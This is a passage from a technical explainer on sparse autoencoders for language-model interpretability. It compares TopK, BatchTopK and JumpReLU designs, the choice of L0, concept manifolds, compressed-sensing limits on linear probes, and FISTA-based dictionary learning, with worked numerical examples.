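- **JumpReLU** keeps a pre-activation if it is above a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each latent.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input.
- **BatchTopK** takes a batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch.

Each rule leaves the values it keeps unchanged and replaces the rest with zero. Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 0.9, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.05 on some token:

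| Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Makhzani and Frey introduced TopK for image recognition in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. TopK lets researchers choose L0 directly, and it avoids shrinkage because it needs no L1 penalty. When Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and refitted their strengths, the strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK ones.

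The drawback is that every token gets exactly k active latents, however much or little it contains. Suppose the same four latents have pre-activations of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02 on a second token. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two, so it counts a latent at 0.2 as active here, although it counted one at 0.35 as inactive on the first token. Whether a TopK SAE detects a concept therefore depends partly on how many stronger concepts are on the same token.

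*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposes BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents per token. With both tokens in one batch, it keeps the four largest of the eight values (0.9, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3), three on the first token and one on the second. In one of the paper's SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens a text, which carries little information.

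After training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to a single threshold for all its latents, so that a token's result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. If the smallest values kept in three batches were 0.30, 0.34 and 0.35, the threshold would be 0.33.

Gao and colleagues found that training an SAE with a low k and raising it later, as one might to help a detector catch more cases, works badly. As they raised k, reconstruction improved slightly and then became much worse, because the SAE had overfitted to its original k. Training on two values at once, k and 4k, mostly fixed this but made reconstruction slightly worse at k itself.

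### How to train a threshold

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU SAEs to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

An L0 penalty depends on how many latents fire, not on how strongly they fire. In a sparse autoencoder with one latent, firing on a feature of magnitude a adds λ to the loss and removes a squared error of a², so the threshold that minimizes the loss is √λ. With λ = 0.09, the threshold is 0.3, and a feature of magnitude 0.4 gets an activation of 0.4. An L1 penalty with the same threshold would reduce that activation to 0.1.

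The difficulty is to find such thresholds by gradient descent, because a threshold is a step, like the gated SAE's gate, and gives no useful slope on any one token. The average loss over all text is smooth, however. Among billions of tokens, some have a pre-activation between 0.30 and 0.31, and raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 turns the latent off on those. The slope of the average loss is

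slope = (B − λ) × p(θ).

Here B is the average increase in squared error when the latent turns off on tokens right at the threshold θ, λ is the penalty saved by turning it off, and p(θ) is the density of tokens at the threshold. If B is greater than λ, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold; if B is smaller, gradient descent raises it. In the one-latent example B is θ², so the slope is zero at θ = √λ, as expected.

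Training estimates this slope from the tokens in a narrow window around the threshold. For example, with θ = 0.3 and a window 0.01 wide, 5 tokens in a batch of 10,000 might fall between 0.295 and 0.305. Dividing that share, 0.0005, by the window's width gives a density of 0.05. If B is 0.06 for those tokens and λ is 0.09, the slope is (0.06 − 0.09) × 0.05 = −0.0015, so the threshold should rise a little. A narrower window contains fewer tokens and gives a noisier estimate, while a wider one includes tokens too far from the threshold to be relevant.

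The SAE still uses the true step to compute activations and uses the substitute slope only to update its weights, a method known as a straight-through estimator. The penalty affects only the thresholds, and the other weights learn only from the reconstruction error.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents were more faithful than gated SAEs at the same L0 and at least as faithful as TopK ones. Human raters found the three kinds about equally interpretable. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Fewer than 0.06% of latents fired this often, but 0.06% of 131,000 is about 79, and 79 such latents would add at least about 8 to L0.

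BatchTopK and JumpReLU are hard to rank. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. But when they ran Gemma on the reconstructions, BatchTopK led to better predictions only at an L0 of 16, the lowest they tried.

### Missed cases and false alarms

L0 is the sum of the rates at which all the latents fire, so a lower L0 generally means higher thresholds. The toy case used earlier for the gated SAE, in which pre-activations vary around 2 when the feature is present and around 0 when it is absent, illustrates the effect on one latent:

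| Threshold | Share of inputs on which it fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 57% | 86% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 93% | 84% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% | 50% |

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a large set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. They looked for latents that detect a word's first letter, a convenient test because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and picked the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. These latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. A latent for a specific word also sometimes fires in place of the one for its first letter, so higher thresholds are not the only cause of the missed cases.

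Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as optimal values, because the results varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off between precision and recall in SynthSAEBench's artificial data, where they know exactly which features are present. As they raised L0 from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell.

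Each of these SAEs was trained separately, and training at a different L0 changes the directions as well as the threshold. If only the threshold changed, L0 could be chosen to suit the task. Someone screening for a rare danger could pick a high L0 and check the false alarms by hand, and someone who wanted clean examples could pick a low one.

### Is there a right L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a right L0, and that most SAEs in use have an L0 below it. Their simplest experiment has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two are present on average. One of them, feature 0, tends to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. They then started another SAE at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each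 picked up a component of feature 0. When the experiment was changed so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents picked up a negative component of it.

A smaller example shows why training rewards this. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and magnitude 1. Both are present on 60% of inputs, and each is present alone on 20%. Only one latent may fire at a time. If each latent matches one feature's direction, the SAE rebuilds only one feature when both are present, for a squared error of 1 on 60% of inputs, or 0.6 on average. A single latent pointing halfway between the features rebuilds the pair perfectly. When one feature is alone, it gives (0.5, 0.5), for a squared error of 0.5 on 40% of inputs, or 0.2 on average. But this latent fires on every input, so its firing doesn't show which features are present.

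Negative components may be the bigger problem for language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative "Harry Potter" component.

In a larger toy model, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they compared three settings:

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent was a mixture, and those for common features were worst |
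| 11 | All the true features |
| 18 | Many correct latents and some mixtures |

An SAE built with the true directions and restricted to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong directions had an error of 2.73. Whenever L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is provably not a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it wherever it starts.

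This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs. Most of the evidence for gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs is that they reconstruct activations better at the same L0. If that L0 is too low, a design that found the true features would rank last. This objection doesn't apply to the interpretability ratings, but those differed little between the designs.

Starting training with L0 too low also causes errors that persist after L0 is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many of the SAE's latents stayed wrong. The SAE still learned the right features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11.

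Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so they propose an indirect sign. If many latents contain bits of the same features, their decoder directions will overlap. They therefore measure

c_dec = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents.

c_dec is the mean absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents' decoder directions. For three perpendicular directions it is 0. If 0.3 times the first direction is added to each of the other two, c_dec rises to about 0.22. In the toy model, c_dec was lowest when L0, the average number of latents active per input, matched the true number of active features.

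They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. The Gemma curve rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of around 200. Sparse probes trained on the latents also had their best average performance around that L0, across more than 100 tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

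That agreement between two very different measures is encouraging, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the method is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one, and that it requires training a series of SAEs. There may also be no single right L0. In another layer of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK cannot correct this because it has one threshold for all latents, whereas JumpReLU can adjust the threshold for each latent. This may be why JumpReLU SAEs did much better in sparse probing at high L0.

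An L0 of 200 is also well above the 25–100 that worked best for first letters. The studies used different SAEs, and the first-letter test allowed only one latent per concept. In at least one of the later comparisons, each probe could combine 16 latents, using one to cancel another's false positives. The best L0 may therefore depend on whether a detector uses one latent or several.

### Weak activations

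At any L0, some activations will be only just above the threshold. A weak activation might be interference from other features or a concept that is present but faint, and a threshold can't distinguish the two when their activations are equal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in their artificial data that F1 fell for every kind of SAE when magnitudes varied more, because faint concepts looked like interference.

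One response is to remove the difference between weak and strong activations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* does this by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1. This made latents easier to interpret, but it increased the reconstruction error and produced more latents that fired extremely often and had no clear meaning. When the researchers adjusted for how often latents fire, ordinary SAEs scored slightly better. Some of the information in the activation strengths had apparently moved into those frequent latents.

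### Concepts with no natural line

Other concepts vary by degree, so a yes-or-no answer doesn't suit them. Text can be more or less formal, and temperatures range from freezing to scorching. A detector for "hot" needs a cut-off, but the concept doesn't define where it should be.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such concepts in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences that differed in a single value, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures, and plotted the activation vectors of the last token. Similar values were close together and formed smooth shapes. Temperatures formed a line, days of the week a circle, years a helix and colours a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation along one of these shapes smoothly changed which words the model was likely to output, so the model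 seems to use these shapes.

The group calls these shapes manifolds, meaning curves and surfaces that may bend through several dimensions. In their framework, an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each manifold that is present:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … 

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each m is a direction multiplied by a magnitude, so its manifold is a straight ray. A circle takes two directions to describe, even though only the angle varies.

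They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. Take the days of the week, placed evenly around a circle:

- In **capture**, a few latents span the whole shape. For example, two latents could have activations 1 + cos t and 1 + sin t, where t is the day's angle. Both are active on all seven days, and their strengths together identify the day.
- In **shattering**, each latent covers its own part of the shape, such as one latent for each day.
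- In **dilution**, many latents cover overlapping parts, and several fire on each day.

Bhalla and colleagues consider capture ideal because it keeps the shape in one piece. For detection, the best arrangement depends on which concept you want to detect. Under capture, either latent perfectly detects that the text mentions a day, but you can't tell which day from the fact that it is active. Its strength doesn't settle that either. If Monday has an angle of 0, then 1 + cos t is 2 on Monday and 1.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday. Under shattering, one latent detects Tuesday perfectly, but its recall for "a day of the week" is only one in seven if all the days are equally common.

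To see which arrangement SAEs learn, the group first used artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, with four present in each input. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when k was near 4. A lower k caused unrelated manifolds to share latents, and a higher k led to dilution. So the number of active latents again affects what the SAE learns, even when the features aren't single directions.

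None of the five SAE designs tested in Llama, including JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, achieved capture. Most had an L0 of roughly 64 to 256. Rebuilding a manifold took far more latents than it has dimensions, which is the sign of dilution, and single latents responded to limited parts of the manifold. For calendar years, most SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. Over two centuries, a latent for years ending in 7 would fire on 20 different years, so its precision for 1987 would be 5% if all years were equally common. Combined with a latent for the 1980s, it would identify the year exactly.

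A detector for such a concept therefore has to read a group of latents, and somebody has to find the group. Latents with similar decoder directions are an obvious place to look, but latents for different parts of one curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents fire together instead. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

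p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. After accounting for all the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should give mostly positive values of Jᵢⱼ within a group, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. A large positive or negative value suggests that the two latents belong to the same manifold.

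These values correctly grouped the latents for colours, days and temperatures. So did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but similarity of decoder directions did not. The test used only nine latents, which the researchers had chosen with the help of labels. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern, and the method can only group latents that the SAE has learned.

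## Can concepts be told apart when their directions overlap?

Imagine a model with only two dimensions and three concepts: "about France" with direction (1, 0), "about cooking" with direction (0, 1), and "about wine" with direction (0.71, 0.71). A text about French cooking, with both concepts at magnitude 1, has the activation vector (1, 1). A text about wine with magnitude 1.41 has exactly the same vector. So does any number of mixtures, such as the one in the last row:

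| France | Cooking | Wine | Active concepts | Sum of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 1.71 |

Minimizing the number of active concepts selects wine. An L1 penalty also selects wine, because that explanation has the smallest sum of absolute activations. If the text was about French cooking, both rules miss two concepts and falsely detect wine. Neither rule accounts for how common each explanation is. If French cooking comes up ten times as often as wine, a detector that always selects wine is wrong ten times out of eleven.

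No algorithm can tell the two texts apart using the vector alone, because they have the same vector. A later layer of the model that received only this vector couldn't tell them apart either.

### When is the sparsest explanation unique?

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a shorter list of measurements. Here the long list contains the magnitudes of all the concepts, and the measurements are the coordinates of the activation vector.

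Suppose two different lists, each with at most k active concepts, produce the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a list with at most 2k nonzero entries that produces the zero vector. So if no set of 2k or fewer directions can cancel out, no two such lists can be confused. In the example, three directions can cancel, since France plus cooking minus 1.41 times wine gives zero. No two of them can, so we can always tell which concept is active if we know there is only one, but we can't always tell if there may be two. Ruling out confusion between pairs would take at least four dimensions, because any four directions in a smaller space can be made to cancel.

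Near-cancellation is also a problem. Take two directions with a cosine of 0.98, and compare a text that has the first concept at magnitude 1 with a text that has the second at magnitude 1. The lists of magnitudes are quite different, but the vectors are only 0.2 apart, so a small amount of noise can turn one concept into the other. The restricted isometry property rules this out. It requires that

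(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every list h with at most 2k nonzero entries, where W is the dictionary and δ is a small number. In plain words, lists that differ clearly must produce vectors that differ clearly. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites the classical result: if δ is below about 0.41, choosing the list with the smallest L1 sum recovers the true magnitudes, and a little noise causes only small errors.

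Random directions have this property with high probability if there are enough dimensions, but a trained model's directions are not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions, so the guarantee may fail for the concepts that are hardest to separate.

### Known and unknown dictionaries

All of this assumes that we know the dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish finding the active concepts with a known dictionary from finding the dictionary itself. Without a restriction on sparsity, the dictionary is not unique, because we can always mix the directions and undo the mixing in the magnitudes.

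Peng and colleagues prove that sparsity can make the dictionary unique too. Suppose K of the true directions are enough to describe any input. Then no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K directions, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some inputs. They give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". That one word describes the two together, but describing a tree on its own now takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

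However, the theorem requires every set of K concepts to occur together in enough different proportions. With a million concepts and K = 100, no collection of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of these sets. The theorem also assumes a version of the restricted isometry property, which excludes dictionaries like the one for France, cooking and wine.

### Why linear encoding doesn't guarantee linear reading

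Even when only one combination of concepts explains an activation, a linear probe may be unable to find it. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, although researchers often treat the two as one claim. Linear accessibility means that each concept has a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the concept's magnitude.

Concepts can overlap and still be accessible, as long as no direction is a linear combination of the others. In the earlier toy SAE, French and tennis overlapped, but an encoder row perpendicular to tennis measured French perfectly. With three concepts in two dimensions, at least one direction must be a combination of the others. A probe for wine that ignored both France, at (1, 0), and cooking, at (0, 1), would have to be perpendicular to both, and the only such vector is (0, 0).

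A threshold doesn't help if magnitudes vary enough. Suppose exactly one of the three concepts is active and the probe is the wine direction. France at magnitude 5 scores 3.5, while wine at magnitude 1 scores 1. Any other probe that responds to wine must also respond to France or to cooking, so one of them will sometimes score higher than wine does. These inputs are still unambiguous. The vector (5, 0) lies exactly along the France direction, so a method that looks for the sparsest explanation would identify France.

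Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions a linear readout needs in general. A probe's reading for one concept is the concept's true magnitude plus interference from every other active concept. If k concepts are active and each contributes up to μ, the interference can reach kμ when all the contributions have the same sign. Keeping the interference below a tolerance ε therefore requires μ to be below ε/k. The overlap between random directions shrinks only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so making the overlap k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

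About k² log m dimensions are enough for m concepts. Garg and colleagues also prove that any linear readout needs at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions. With fewer, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those shift its output in the same direction, and an input containing only those k makes the probe give the wrong answer. For yes-or-no concepts, adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't lower this bound, so it also applies to the encoder of a basic SAE.

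Nonlinear methods need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had already used this bound from compressed sensing to limit how much superposition a network could have. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the two bounds for a million concepts with 100 active, and the same formulas give the other rows:

| Active concepts, out of a million | Nonlinear recovery | Linear recovery |
|---|---|---|
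| 10 | 115 | 500 |
| 30 | 310 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 |

A typical model with 4,096 dimensions is large enough for nonlinear recovery in every row, but too small for linear recovery in the last row. These figures leave out constant factors. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The constant for linear recovery is unknown, so the position of 4,096 between the two requirements is only approximate.

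### How bad is linear reading in practice?

The linear bound also covers the worst case, in which a probe must work for every possible combination of concepts. Vompa shows that for random directions and one fixed combination, about k log m dimensions are enough with high probability, because the interference from different concepts mostly cancels.

We can estimate what this means for 100 active concepts out of a million in 4,096 dimensions. If every active concept has magnitude 1, the interference on each reading is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If the magnitudes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 0.09. Reading every concept with a dot product and a threshold then gives these results for one token:

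| Magnitudes of active concepts | Threshold | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.5 | 690 | 99.9% |
| All 1 | 0.7 | 4 | 97% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 60% |

The low threshold gives 690 false alarms and 100 correct detections, although each probe ranks its examples almost perfectly. Raising the threshold nearly solves the problem if all concepts have equal magnitudes. If the magnitudes vary, a threshold high enough to prevent false alarms also misses the weak concepts. Linear reading therefore works better than the figure of 20,000 suggests, at least for strong concepts with unrelated directions, which is consistent with supervised linear probes doing well on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. Nonlinear recovery can help most when concepts are weak or have similar directions.

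### Solving each input separately

An ordinary SAE computes each latent's pre-activation separately, from a fixed row of weights. If two latents have similar directions, evidence that one of them is active should count against the other, but the encoder has no further step in which to make this correction. Per-sample sparse coding does make it, by solving an optimisation problem for each vector:

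minimise ½‖x − Wh‖² + λ Σ hᵢ, with every hᵢ ≥ 0.

The difference between the encoder's answer and the best answer is called the amortisation gap. ("Amortised" means that training pays the cost of learning a shortcut once, and every later input uses it.)

FISTA, short for "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm", is a standard way to solve the problem:

1. Start with every magnitude at zero.
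2. Rebuild the vector from the current magnitudes and subtract it from x. What remains is the residual.
3. Take the dot product of the residual with each direction, multiply it by a step size η, and add the result to that direction's magnitude.
4. Subtract ηλ from every magnitude, and replace negative results with zero.
5. Return to step 2, but begin from a point slightly beyond the latest magnitudes, in the direction they last moved.

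The extrapolation in step 5 makes the algorithm faster, and without it the method is called ISTA. Here is how ISTA handles the text about France with vector (5, 0), using η = 0.5 and λ = 0.2:

| Round | France | Cooking | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 4.37 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 4.78 | 0 | 0 |

Wine's magnitude starts out large because its direction overlaps with France's. As France accounts for more of the vector, less of the residual lies along wine's direction, and wine's magnitude eventually falls to zero. France ends at 4.8 instead of 5 because of shrinkage.

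Matching pursuit, another iterative method, selects the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the residual. It never revises a magnitude once it has assigned it, which causes errors when directions overlap. For the earlier French text about tennis, with true magnitudes of 5 and 2, matching pursuit assigns 6.2 to French because the tennis component adds to the dot product with the French direction. It then assigns only 1.28 to tennis.

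The better method can depend on the model. Vompa compared a one-pass TopK SAE with SAEs that refine their answers iteratively. On activations from the image model CLIP, the iterative versions raised the share of variance explained from 0.70 to about 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, 16 rounds of joint refinement led to worse predictions than a single pass, while matching pursuit more than halved the damage to the predictions. Vompa argues that removing the largest contributions first works well on Qwen because a few of its magnitudes are enormous.

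### Unseen combinations of familiar concepts

A trained encoder can also rely on correlations in its training data that don't hold for new inputs. If every training text about France also concerns food, an encoder or a probe can learn to detect France partly by detecting food, and then miss France in a text about French physicists. FISTA doesn't rely on such correlations, because it uses only the vector and the dictionary.

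Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They added together random directions with magnitudes between 0 and 1, and the task was to decide whether concept 1 had a magnitude above 0.5. Whenever concept 1 was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data.

As an oracle baseline, the group gave FISTA the true dictionary. FISTA then classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size they tried, from 50 concepts to 10,000. The task is therefore solvable, and superposition does not make the failures of other methods unavoidable.

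The other methods had to learn from the training data. DL-FISTA learns its own dictionary by alternating between finding magnitudes for the training vectors with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary to fit them. With up to 500 concepts, it reached an accuracy of about 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts, it was less accurate than the probe. Classifiers trained on the SAEs' latents had no consistent advantage over those trained on the raw vectors.

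The group then tested whether the SAEs' errors came from the encoder or the dictionary by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. They measured the correlation between each concept's true magnitude and that of its matched latent, averaged over concepts. Most of the SAEs hardly improved, and their scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. DL-FISTA scored 0.75–0.95 in the settings where it could learn a good dictionary. Many of the SAEs' directions were wrong, and better inference cannot recover a concept whose direction is missing from the dictionary.

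With 5,000 concepts and 10 active, the SAEs were very poor detectors. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per input, and about 1% of them were right. The TopK SAE activated the correct number of latents, but only 3% of them were right. DL-FISTA's dictionary was also bad with this many concepts.

These failures are weaker evidence about SAEs in general than they seem, because the comparison across sizes used only 5,000 training vectors. With 5,000 concepts and 10 active at a time, each concept appears in about 10 training vectors. A separate experiment varied the amount of data but used only 100 concepts. DL-FISTA needed about 1,000 vectors to learn that dictionary almost perfectly, while the SAEs still did badly with 100,000. That test put 10 active concepts in 47 dimensions, so interference was unusually strong for a one-pass encoder.

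Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latents of two real models and tested them on eight text-classification datasets:

| Average accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| SAE | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 92.2% | 95.6% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw probe on six. Its average lead over the raw probe was only 0.2 percentage points in both models. The test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, and there is no public benchmark of natural text in which known combinations of concepts are kept out of the training data. The results therefore show that per-sample coding is practical with 16,384 directions, but the failure on new combinations has been shown only on artificial data.

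### Learning the dictionary with better magnitudes

If the dictionary is the problem, poor inference during training could still be the cause. An SAE updates its dictionary using the magnitudes from its own encoder, so errors in the magnitudes can push the directions the wrong way. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, designed ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning) to avoid this. Each training step has three parts:

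1. FISTA chooses which directions are active on each input.
2. A refit without the L1 penalty, like the one statisticians use after the Lasso, corrects the magnitudes of those directions.
3. The dictionary changes to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty when two directions active on the same input are too similar.

For each active direction, ConSDL finds the most similar other active direction and, if their cosine s exceeds a margin μ, adds a penalty that grows with (s − μ)². This makes the dictionary less likely to store the same direction twice. But some distinct concepts may have similar directions and be active together, as "Christmas" and "December" might. The penalty would then push the learned directions further apart than the true ones.

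Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on artificial data in 16 settings, with between 3,072 and 12,288 true directions in 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active. In some settings all concepts were equally common, and in others a few were far more common than the rest. ConSDL recovered the directions and magnitudes almost perfectly in every setting. The SAEs did well in the easier settings but much worse when there were many directions or very unequal frequencies.

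Choi and colleagues also repeated the test of replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA. These results are for equally common concepts. The third column is the average cosine between learned and true directions, and the last two give the average correlation with the true magnitudes:

| SAE | True directions | Quality of dictionary | Encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
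| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Differences in dictionary quality explain most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. FISTA corrects most of the encoder's errors when the dictionary is good, but makes almost no difference when the dictionary is bad, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found. Both groups conclude that the dictionary matters most, but Choi and colleagues add that better inference during training can help produce a good one.

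It's less clear why ConSDL worked with 12,288 directions while DL-FISTA failed with 5,000. Choi and colleagues used a million training vectors, so even in their largest setting each concept appeared about 4,900 times on average. They left DL-FISTA out of their comparison because they couldn't get it to train stably. Their tests on real activations suggest that the refit matters a great deal. With neither the refit nor the similarity penalty, about 80% of the 12,288 directions learned from Pythia-160M never became active. Adding the refit fixed this but left about 3,200 near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty removed.

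The artificial data also did not include the hardest cases. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 or less, and each concept was active independently of the others. ConSDL's near-perfect scores are therefore evidence that it can handle many concepts and unequal frequencies, but they provide little evidence about how well it handles concepts with strongly overlapping directions.

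### Agreement between training runs

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Choi and colleagues measured consistency instead. They trained each method three times with different random seeds, then paired and compared the directions from different runs. They did this for two language models (GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M) and two image models.

On average, ConSDL's paired directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and their magnitudes had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. On Pythia-160M, the best SAE's directions were slightly more consistent than ConSDL's.

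Disagreement between runs is a useful warning sign, since two runs that disagree can't both have found the true dictionary. In the artificial data, consistency was also strongly correlated with correctness. But a consistent method can give the same wrong answer every time. For example, a sparsity rule would select wine over French cooking in every run.

Better consistency also didn't lead to better detection. Choi and colleagues tested probes that read one or five latents on 113 text-classification tasks:

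| Average AUC | Pythia-160M, one latent | Pythia-160M, five latents | GPT-2 Small, one latent | GPT-2 Small, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

One possible reason is that ConSDL tends to learn narrower concepts. A ReLU SAE had one latent for baseball, while ConSDL had several, including ones for team names, pitching and field positions. A probe for baseball would need many of them. ConSDL is also slow. With 12,288 directions on Pythia-160M, it took about 22 times as long per token as a TopK SAE to compute magnitudes, and about 10 times as long to train. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

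### Overlap depends on the coordinates

The amount of overlap between two directions also depends on how we scale the coordinates. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are perpendicular. If we multiply the first coordinate of every vector by 100, they become (60, 0.8) and (80, −0.6), which have a cosine of 0.9998. No information is lost, because we can divide by 100 again, but training an SAE on the new coordinates will penalize errors in the first one far more.

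Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied this effect near the end of a network, where a final matrix turns the activation vector into a score for each possible output. This matrix can stretch some directions much more than others. Xiao and Wilson created artificial data from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time, and stretched the space by factors of up to 100. SAEs trained on the data before stretching learned directions with an average cosine of 0.84 to the true ones, compared with 0.50 for SAEs trained after stretching.

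Removing the stretch does not always help, however. When Xiao and Wilson created the concepts in the stretched space instead, removing the stretch lowered the average from 0.84 to 0.48. In another test, they varied the similarity of the true directions, the number of active concepts and the learning rate. With the strongest stretch, removing it helped in 10 of 12 settings, and the similarity of the directions was one factor that affected the outcome. For a real model, nobody knows in advance which coordinates make the concepts easiest to separate.

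A linear change of coordinates can increase the angle between two nearly parallel directions, but it can't make a direction independent of others that combine to produce it exactly. For example, if the direction for wine is a combination of the directions for French and cooking, it will still be one after the change, so the change can't separate French cooking from wine.

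## What happens when concepts occur together or contain one another?

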